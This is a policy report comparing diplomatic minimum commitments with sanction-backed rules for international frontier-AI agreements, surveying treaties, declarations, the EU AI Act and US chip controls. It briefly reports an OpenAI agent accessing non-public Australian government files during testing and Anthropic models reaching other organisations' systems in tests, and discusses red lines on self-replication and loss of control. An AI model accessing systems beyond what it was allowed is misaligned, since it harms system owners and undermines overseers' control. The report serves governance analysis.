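# Enforcing international agreements on frontier AI: diplomatic minimum commitments or sanctions

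## What is the choice between a diplomatic floor and sanction-backed rules?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them. Writers on treaties tend to include danger in the definition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose systems that could threaten global security. A few companies in a few countries build such systems, and some governments now want to limit or supervise that work jointly. They have to decide how to uphold any agreement they reach. One option is a diplomatic floor, a set of minimum commitments that states maintain through reporting, review and diplomatic pressure, and that any state may exceed. The other is a single set of rules for all states, with penalties fixed in advance for those that break the rules or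 refuse to join.

### Why one state cannot do it alone

A frontier system can do harm far from its developer's country. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September 2026 that an agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software by itself.) An Australian review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data, so the damage was small. But the incident happened during testing, before the system had any customers, so an Australian rule on which AI products companies may sell there would not have prevented it.

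*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two further reasons for acting internationally. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking who is building what requires cooperation. Without an agreement, competition between states could also push them to neglect safety.

Competition also threatens an agreement once it exists, because one state's advances can cancel the effect of another's restraint. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a scenario in which the NATO members and China agree to cap the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. A state outside the agreement, which had been well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap, which would put it roughly level with the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so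 Finke recommends letting parties leave on four months' notice, which would give them time to stay ahead of the newcomer. On this reasoning, the cap lasts only while outsiders stay behind or join. Finke considers the scenario pessimistic, since the signatories would have strong reasons to press the remaining states to sign.

### The basic terms

The term "international agreement" loosely covers both treaties and political declarations. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty more strictly, as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A state that has bound itself to an agreement, for instance by ratifying a treaty, is a party, and any other state is a non-party. A breach is a party's failure to do what the agreement requires, whether it is unwilling or unable to comply.

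Verification is how parties check whether others are keeping an agreement, through methods such as inspections, satellite images and records of chip sales. Enforcement is how they respond to what they find. A sanction is a penalty that states impose on another state, or on its firms, for breaching an agreement or refusing to join it. It could be a tariff, a closed market or, in this field, a refusal to supply AI chips. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) describes withholding chips as a possible response both to violators and to states that never joined.

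*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an agreement into three components: rules that define what the parties commit to, an institutional structure that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms for verifying and enforcing compliance, such as chip tracking or site inspections. The dispute over floors and sanctions is mostly about the rules and the penalties, but both are of little use if nobody can tell whether a party has complied.

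### Two separate choices

The choice between a diplomatic floor and sanction-backed rules involves two decisions, though people usually present it as a single choice between a light agreement and a strict one. Negotiators have to decide how much the agreement requires and whether it requires the same of every party. They also have to decide what happens when a party falls short. They could combine these decisions in any way, and an example exists for each of the four combinations.

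The light design usually sets a modest minimum without penalties. The nearest existing example is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026 (text published by Government.nl). The signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents and publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format. Each country's authorities still establish or recognise the safety standards that apply there, and the declaration sets no consequences for falling short.

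*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the usual form of the strict design. It proposes a coalition of states that would restrict frontier development until it is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The coalition would limit training computation and restrict some kinds of research, enforcing these rules first through diplomacy and economic sanctions.

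The usual contrast leaves out two mixed designs, one of which is a diplomatic floor backed by penalties. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal of this kind by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. Each country could still ask for more, but a company that ignored the minimum would lose access to those markets.

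The other mixed design has uniform rules and no agreed penalties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states add special features to many of their data-centre AI chips to prove to one another that they are following common norms. The chips would verify compliance without enforcing it. Each state would understand that if it cheats or stops providing proof, the others will retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. That expectation is a kind of deterrent, but the parties have not agreed on the response in advance, and the retaliation they expect would end the agreement as well as punish the cheat.

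| | No penalty agreed beforehand | Penalty agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Floor:** a common minimum that states may exceed | The declaration of November 2026: incident sharing and published evaluations, with standards left to each country | A shared market-access condition: companies pass agreed tests and audits or lose the market |
| **Uniform rules:** the same obligations, level and date for every party | A pact on common norms that states verify through their chips, with retaliation expected but not laid down | A coalition that limits training computation and enforces the limits with economic sanctions |

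The distinction between the columns is fairly sharp, but the one between the rows is less so, because a floor also applies to every state, and a state under uniform rules could usually choose to be stricter at home. They differ in how much of the eventual standard the agreement itself fixes. A floor sets the least a state must do and leaves the rest to national choice, while uniform rules set the whole obligation and its start date.

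People often treat the two decisions as one because a penalty needs a rule precise enough for a breach to be proved. The signatories in Paris recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and it is hard to imagine anyone proving a breach of that. But a small commitment can also be precise. A duty to report every serious incident within three days would be modest, and states could attach a penalty to it.

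An agreement can also move from one cell to another over time. The superintelligence proposal has a staged version that starts with confidence-building and transparency and builds up to the full set of restrictions. The rationale is that arms control has historically developed this way.

### Binding is not the same as enforced

An agreement is legally binding if international law obliges the parties to keep it. The preamble to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) calls the principle that parties must keep their treaties "universally recognized". An agreement is enforced if a party that breaks it faces consequences. People who call for a "binding" agreement often mean one with penalties, but an agreement can be legally binding without them.

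A treaty can therefore bind its parties fully with almost nothing to enforce it. Finke assumes that great powers that signed a cap on training would face only minor material consequences for cheating, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade, and Finke is uncertain whether trade between states with and without advanced AI will remain worthwhile. A more hopeful proposal in the literature would have signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would prevent violations without the need for sanctions, but states would first have to build the infrastructure.

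Enforcement is also possible without a binding agreement. As Baker notes, the United States has used its own export laws to restrict China's ability to acquire advanced chips. These restrictions burden China and did not require a treaty between the two countries.

The distinction affects how to read criticism of existing declarations. After Canada signed the Paris declaration, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quoted the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who did not object to the content but expected the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up. Hiring those regulators would address his concern whether or not the declaration became a treaty, while a treaty alone would change only its legal status.

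The Vienna Convention also lets a state withdraw from a binding treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If penalties apply only to parties, a state that finds them too heavy can give notice and leave, which is one reason some designs also penalize non-parties.

### Penalties on states and penalties on firms

States sign treaties, but companies train nearly all of the most capable models. Baker sees two ways for an international regime to regulate these companies. The treaty can require each party to impose the rules through its domestic law, or it can place duties directly on corporations, which is rarer in international law. Either way, states would probably still be mainly responsible for enforcing the rules and remedying breaches.

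This arrangement can fail in two ways. First, a company may break the national law that puts the treaty into effect, and its government may fine it. That fine is not a sanction in the sense used here, because no state has penalised another, and it may well be evidence that the government is doing what it promised. Second, the government may never pass the law, or may pass it and not enforce it. Only then does the question of penalising a state arise. The EU's AI Act already works at the company level, setting binding rules and fines for breaking them, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Some proposals give the two levels separate institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs national regulation of frontier developers with an international agency to monitor safeguards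 and a separate agreement on advanced chips.

Under a diplomatic floor, governments could promise each other very little, with no penalties between them, and still punish their own companies severely under domestic law.

Market-access conditions fall between the levels, and exactly where depends on their details. Under the LaForge and Orr proposal, the condition concerns what the company does, so an American developer could pass the tests and keep its customers even if the United States never joined any agreement. If a market instead admitted only companies whose governments had signed up, the same developer would lose sales because of its government's choice, however careful its own work. The measure would then be a sanction on the state, although the company would bear the loss.

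### Five tests for comparing designs

The number of states that sign an agreement matters less than whether the states most relevant to the risk have joined. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither government signed in Paris. A small group of leading states can agree faster than the whole world, but Baker warns that such a group would lack legitimacy and that other states might be less willing to join later.

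Compute thresholds are the easiest way to see how much an agreement demands. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for an international agreement with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A lower threshold demands more because it covers more training runs. The threshold also needs regular revision because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

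Compliance is the next test, and the one most easily misread. If thirty states without large data centres signed a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, all of them would comply, but the ban would change nothing. Treaties can get credit for good behaviour when the states that join are mainly those that would have behaved well anyway, which is called the selection effect. The useful comparison is between what parties do and what they would have done without the agreement.

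Compliance figures are also less reliable when breaches are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search by governments would find more. But satellites become unreliable somewhere below 10 megawatts, the size of a site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold to make an agreement more demanding therefore also makes it harder to verify.

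The last test is who bears the burden, which often falls on someone other than the intended target. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. International penalties can likewise harm the target state's trading partners and customers. Obligations also burden states that comply with them. Baker expects that countries with small AI sectors may want something in return for limiting what they can build, such as access to the most advanced systems, and many developing states would also need staff and money to carry out the commitments.

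## What have states agreed so far, and does any of it carry penalties?

Since 2024, governments have produced a convention, two UN bodies, several declarations and a bilateral arrangement on AI. None of these sets a penalty for a state that fails to meet its commitments. The penalties that do exist come from measures that the EU and the United States adopted without global agreement. The EU can fine providers of AI models under its own law, and the United States controls who may buy advanced chips.

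### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty in the group is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and China has not signed. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

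Parties must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom with private companies, and can either apply the same obligations to them or take other suitable measures. They must also assess and manage risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

Little of this applies to frontier development. Article 3 excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A dangerous training run in a company's own data centre would probably fall outside the convention, at least until the system affected people outside the company.

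Each party reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. A government that ignored its duties would therefore face little more than criticism from the others.

### The UN bodies and the G20 principles

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence once a year and may not prescribe policy. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI or gives states a duty they could breach. The United States still voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. China wants the UN to have the central role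 in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The United States has had more success with the G20, whose members include China, Russia and the EU. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The official account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), emphasises basic research, commercialisation and trusted adoption. More contentiously, the principles advise governments to apply "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches" where appropriate and write new rules only for what those cannot address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules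 on AI, emerging tech* reports that they also advise governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI and to weigh the cost of delaying new products. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), a White House official had said beforehand that the United States would press for this.

The Carolina Principles are non-binding, and they are hard to class as either minimum commitments or uniform rules because much of the text advises states against doing too much. Ámbito's *Qué dicen los "Principios de Carolina", el documento firmado por el G20* describes rules that governments should adapt to their own circumstances and to the maturity of each technology, with supervised test environments where companies can try products under relaxed rules. A country that set up a strict AI regulator would be ignoring some of this advice, but it would face no penalty.

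Some disagreement remained despite the unanimity. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, supported more innovation but warned about attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The ministers sent the Principles to their leaders for formal adoption at the Miami summit in December.

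### Two declarations from Paris

France has convened two groups of signatories. The first, at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, included 61 countries, among them China, India, Germany and France, but not the United States or Britain, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Their declaration set out broad aims for open and inclusive AI.

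The second, the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 (also called the Paris Call), is narrower and asks for more. Besides the incident sharing and published evaluations described above, developers undertake to disclose known risks and plan how to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and the non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. These details come from the French presidency's announcement, which included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

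The directory may be the most useful part, because it would let anyone see whether a company that promised to publish its evaluations had done so. This is a form of review, but it depends on somebody checking, and it affects the companies more than the governments that signed with them.

It is unclear exactly which governments signed, because the published lists differ. The text on the Dutch government's website lists nine, but the Canadian prime minister's office named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which relays the Canadian list, adds that the declaration remains open to new signatories, and this may explain the difference. Japan and Britain are not on the Canadian list, although their prime ministers took part in the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi,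 spoke in favour of more exchange on risk assessment.

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, although their government did not. Sabah does not name Google, Meta or xAI among the signatories.

### The United States and China

The arrangement between the United States and China matters more than any of these texts for who is covered, because the two countries have the leading developers, but it is also the least finished. After Trump's state visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). They had held a first round by 24 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

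At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments described the agreement in similar terms, except that the Americans preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu made the same complaint in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asking whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

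Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for a channel between the US and China to work, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar, something like an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Triolo is right, the channel depends on domestic reporting rules at least as much as on diplomacy.

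Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the day after the meeting that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

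Bessent then described a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. That is a serious weakness because the two governments could disagree in good faith about what counts as a major operation or as involvement, and they would have no text to consult.

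Even before Shenzhen, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be the next chance to put the guardrails in writing.

### Penalties that exist without an agreement

The EU's AI Act carries penalties for developers. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test the model itself and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,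 whichever is higher.

These rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies whose governments never agreed to them. But a company can avoid them by not offering its model there, and its home government pays no part of the fine.

The EU goes further and can penalise its own members. If a member state ignores a Court of Justice ruling that it has broken EU law, including the AI Act, the court can order it to pay a financial penalty. This is the closest thing to an agreed penalty on states for failing to carry out AI rules. But it depends on a court, a common market and decades of integration, so it is weak evidence of what the United States and China would accept.

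The United States restricts the supply of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department already required licences for exporting them to about 40 countries, and for selling them anywhere to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). China could still buy some good chips under licence, up to Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A new rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting round the controls through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

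A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies from these restricted states. The threshold corresponds to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sellers must also keep records of how a data centre vets its customers, and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign to resolve before the sale. Even chips already installed can come under the rule if the data centre starts serving a restricted customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). US law punishes wilful violations of export controls with fines and up to 20 years in prison.

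The rule also affects host states. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips will be diverted to China, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers that need special licences. This threat is closer to a sanction than anything in the agreements above, because it would penalise a state for failing to police its own territory. The expectation of such a rule may already be changing behaviour in Malaysia, where the trade minister announced the week before its publication that data centres would have to disclose their chip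 imports and power use.

However, the chip controls have a large gap as a way of making frontier AI safer, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters and not on how carefully it works. A Chinese developer that tested its models to the highest standard would still need a licence, so the controls give it no reason to test. They are also easy to reverse. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the United States had never enforced, and with it a control on exports of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The controls also invite retaliation from China, which supplies critical minerals that American industry needs. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain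 chip row*.

| Instrument | Who is in | Notable absences | Duty | Review | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | US, UK, EU, Canada, Japan and others (signed) | China | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; manage risks | Reports to a conference of parties | Criticism; negotiation of disputes |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 61 countries, including China, India and France | US, UK | Broad shared aims | None fixed | None |
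| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Open to all UN members | US opposed the panel's membership | None on states | The panel's yearly report on the evidence | None |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | All G20 members, including the US, China and the EU | States outside the G20 | Advice to regulate lightly and by sector | None announced | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | Everyone else | Talk; alert each other to serious incidents | Further meetings | None |
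| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Six to nine governments, including France and Canada; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others | US, China; UK not on Canada's list, Japan uncertain | Share incidents; publish evaluations | Public directory of results | None |
| EU AI Act, fines on model providers since August 2026 | EU members; any company that sells there | Companies that stay out of the EU market | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission can inspect and test | Fines up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
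| US chip controls, expanded November 2026 | Anyone who trades in covered chips | Chips made without US technology | Obtain a licence; check customers | Sellers' records; government investigation | Fines, prison, loss of supply; possible measures against host states |

### Why the wording is voluntary

The only agreements that the United States and China both back are the Carolina Principles and their own bilateral arrangement, which commit them to very little. China has not joined the convention, the United States has not joined either Paris declaration, and neither country has joined the one that would have their developers publish evaluations. France and Canada, which have smaller frontier developers in Mistral and Cohere, have signed more agreements than either.

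American officials defend voluntary wording mainly as better for economic growth. Vice-President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that regulation should promote AI and that a new industrial revolution would not happen if developers could not take risks. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said in Shenzhen that AI needs watching. American officials plainly also want to stay ahead of China, and a binding limit would hold back the United States as well as China.

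China's objection is about who makes the rules. Eastland reported that, before the Chapel Hill meeting, a Chinese state media account accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. China has meanwhile built its own network, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Japan's objection is milder. Takaichi said in November that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which a uniform rule would make difficult.

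Voluntary wording probably does help win signatures. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called even the non-binding Carolina text an "enormous amount of work", and it is hard to believe that China and Russia would have accepted the same text with penalties attached. But the Principles asked for hardly any new safety measures, so their signatures don't show that states would accept demanding minimum commitments without penalties. The November declaration is better evidence of that, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Britain plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027 and to push for international standards.

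## What would a diplomatic floor for frontier AI contain, and what speaks for it?

The agreements governments have signed so far require too little to show what a diplomatic floor could achieve. A more serious version, still only a few pages long, would prohibit a handful of outcomes, require developers to test their most capable models before release, and oblige governments to tell one another about dangerous incidents. Each party would also name a contact office for other governments, publish regular reports on what it has done, and answer questions at a review meeting. A party that fell short would face criticism from the others but no penalty.

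### What the text would say

The table gives one way to draft these duties. The time limits are illustrative, and negotiators could change them without altering the design.

| Component | Minimum duty | What each state decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outcomes | Ban the release of models that substantially help people make biological or chemical weapons, and the development of models that nobody can reliably shut down | Further bans; which authority enforces them |
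| Testing before release | Make developers above an agreed threshold test for these outcomes and give the results to a public authority | Who runs the tests; whether a model passes |
| Incident notification | Warn affected states within three days of learning of a serious incident or near miss | How companies must report at home |
| National contact point | Name an office with technical staff that answers at all hours | Which ministry runs it |
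| Regular reports | Publish a yearly account, in a common format, of laws passed, models tested and incidents | What else to disclose |
| Review meeting | Answer other parties' questions in public every year and reconsider the threshold on a fixed schedule | Whether to follow recommendations |

The prohibitions are the hardest part to word. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, separates prohibited uses of AI from prohibited behaviours of AI systems. Letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons is a use, which a government can prevent by giving orders to its own forces. For a behaviour such as self-replication without explicit human authorisation, somebody has to test whether the model is capable of it.

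Some of the campaign's examples prohibit developing a system, and others prohibit only deploying it. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, so the duty to report incidents has to cover unreleased systems too.

Drafters of a testing commitment have to settle who has to prove what. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of leading AI scientists, would require developers to show convincingly that a model will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous experiments or mathematical proof. A floor could adopt that principle and still let each national authority judge the evidence. A lax authority could then approve almost anything, so the parties would need to publish at least a summary of the results.

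The Australian case suggests that the contact point matters. OpenAI told the government about the intrusion months later, in a message to a general e-mail address, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). A named office and a reporting deadline would have addressed both problems. The definition of an incident matters too, because the agent reached no sensitive personal data, and a duty limited to serious harm might have excused OpenAI and its government from reporting the intrusion at all. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked for openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

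Drafters could start from the Council of Europe convention's rules on reports and reviews, but its two-year limit for a first report is slow for frontier AI. Yearly reports seem more sensible.

### The published versions

The most detailed scheme is in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper that the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July. The scheme has three layers. The first is a narrow binding core that covers loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The second is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared evaluation methods and common formats for incident reports. The third leaves everything else, including rules on deployment, content and data, to each state.

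Stauffacher's model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra capital requirements and closer supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and left the rest of banking to national regulators. They identified those banks by combining measurements such as size with expert judgement. For AI, Stauffacher would combine a compute threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state of the art. That threshold is ten to a hundred times the EU AI Act's, so the core would apply to very few models.

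This combined threshold has two problems. A developer can demonstrate a model's capability only once the model exists, so before training starts, governments could judge it only by its compute figure. And if a model must meet both conditions, the second company to reach a dangerous capability might escape the rules, because its model would no longer be ahead of the state of the art. Measuring capability against a fixed list of dangerous tasks would avoid the second problem.

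The scheme would also give states access to the technology in return for accepting a binding core, which Stauffacher expects most of them to reject otherwise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many people in the Global South think that promise was poorly kept, so the help with AI would have to be funded and come early.

The core is binding, but Stauffacher names no penalty for breaking it. In that respect it belongs with the floors, even though its obligations would be the same for every developer above the threshold. More importantly, the paper defines which risks and systems the core covers but does not list what a government must do about them. The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), one of the works from which Stauffacher takes the list of extreme risks, comes closer to a set of duties by surveying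 tools that governments already use, including testing before release, reporting obligations, incident response and restrictions on some high-risk uses.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, presented a shorter list of proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to ChannelNews (2026), he wanted states to begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted them to build evaluation and verification systems that keep up with the technology, so that governments can see what the leading models can do and check one another's compliance. His third proposal was for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, along with a system for reporting incidents that significantly affect global security.

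None of the three includes a penalty. Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome, since common standards would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic would have much to report too. It disclosed four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

The red-lines campaign is older than either scheme and has broader support. It began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers do not endorse particular prohibitions but report that the same six areas came up in each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive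 cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. A treaty would be based on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee how states carry it out.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* goes beyond a diplomatic floor, because it calls for "robust enforcement mechanisms" and would have national governments impose severe penalties on companies that violate the red lines. The organisers do not specify what would happen to a state that failed to impose those penalties. Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline, since in late November Guterres was asking them to develop a framework within a further year.

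*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) offers the smallest starting point, a "level zero" agreement to prevent one catastrophe that every state fears, such as an autonomous AI system escaping control. The agreement would leave out human rights and other values that divide governments. It would include basic safety requirements, a system to signal and oversee advanced development, and a joint response to crises. Willing states could add optional protocols later.

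### How it is meant to work without penalties

Suppose a party requires developers to test models before release but exempts models that a company uses only internally. Under a floor, the exemption would appear in the government's yearly report, because the common format would include a question about it. Journalists, researchers and legislators could then use the report at home, and other governments would know where to direct their questions.

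Nuclear testing is an encouraging example of how publicity can restrain states. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring network operates anyway, and Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world.

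The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. The end of the Cold War probably reduced the demand for tests, and late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume them. More importantly, a training run doesn't produce a seismic signal as a nuclear explosion does, so publicity under an AI floor would depend mostly on what governments and companies chose to disclose, unless the parties also agreed on inspections or technical monitoring.

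The next step is peer review at the annual meeting, where other parties would ask why the exemption exists and whether the government plans to end it. The government's delegation would have to answer on the record, and the following year's meeting would start from that answer. The government might have a good reason, or it might lack the staff to supervise internal use, in which case another party could offer help. If it refused to change, the parties could only publish a critical finding.

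Shared technical standards work differently, because they offer a practical benefit. If two countries recognise each other's tests, a developer can test a model once and release it in both. Stauffacher relies on this in the voluntary layer, because differing standards are expensive for everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to ask the Security Council for common measures of AI capabilities and of companies' safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. These would also make the yearly reports comparable. But countries would save money by sharing any test, even a weak one, so the savings give them no reason to choose a demanding one.

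Reputation is supposed to supply that reason. If a government repeatedly misses reports and leaves questions unanswered, others may be slower to trust it in later negotiations or to accept its safety certificates. The pressure is weakest on a state that others cannot do without. Developers may feel it more, because customers can choose between them and a public record of test results would show which companies had published nothing.

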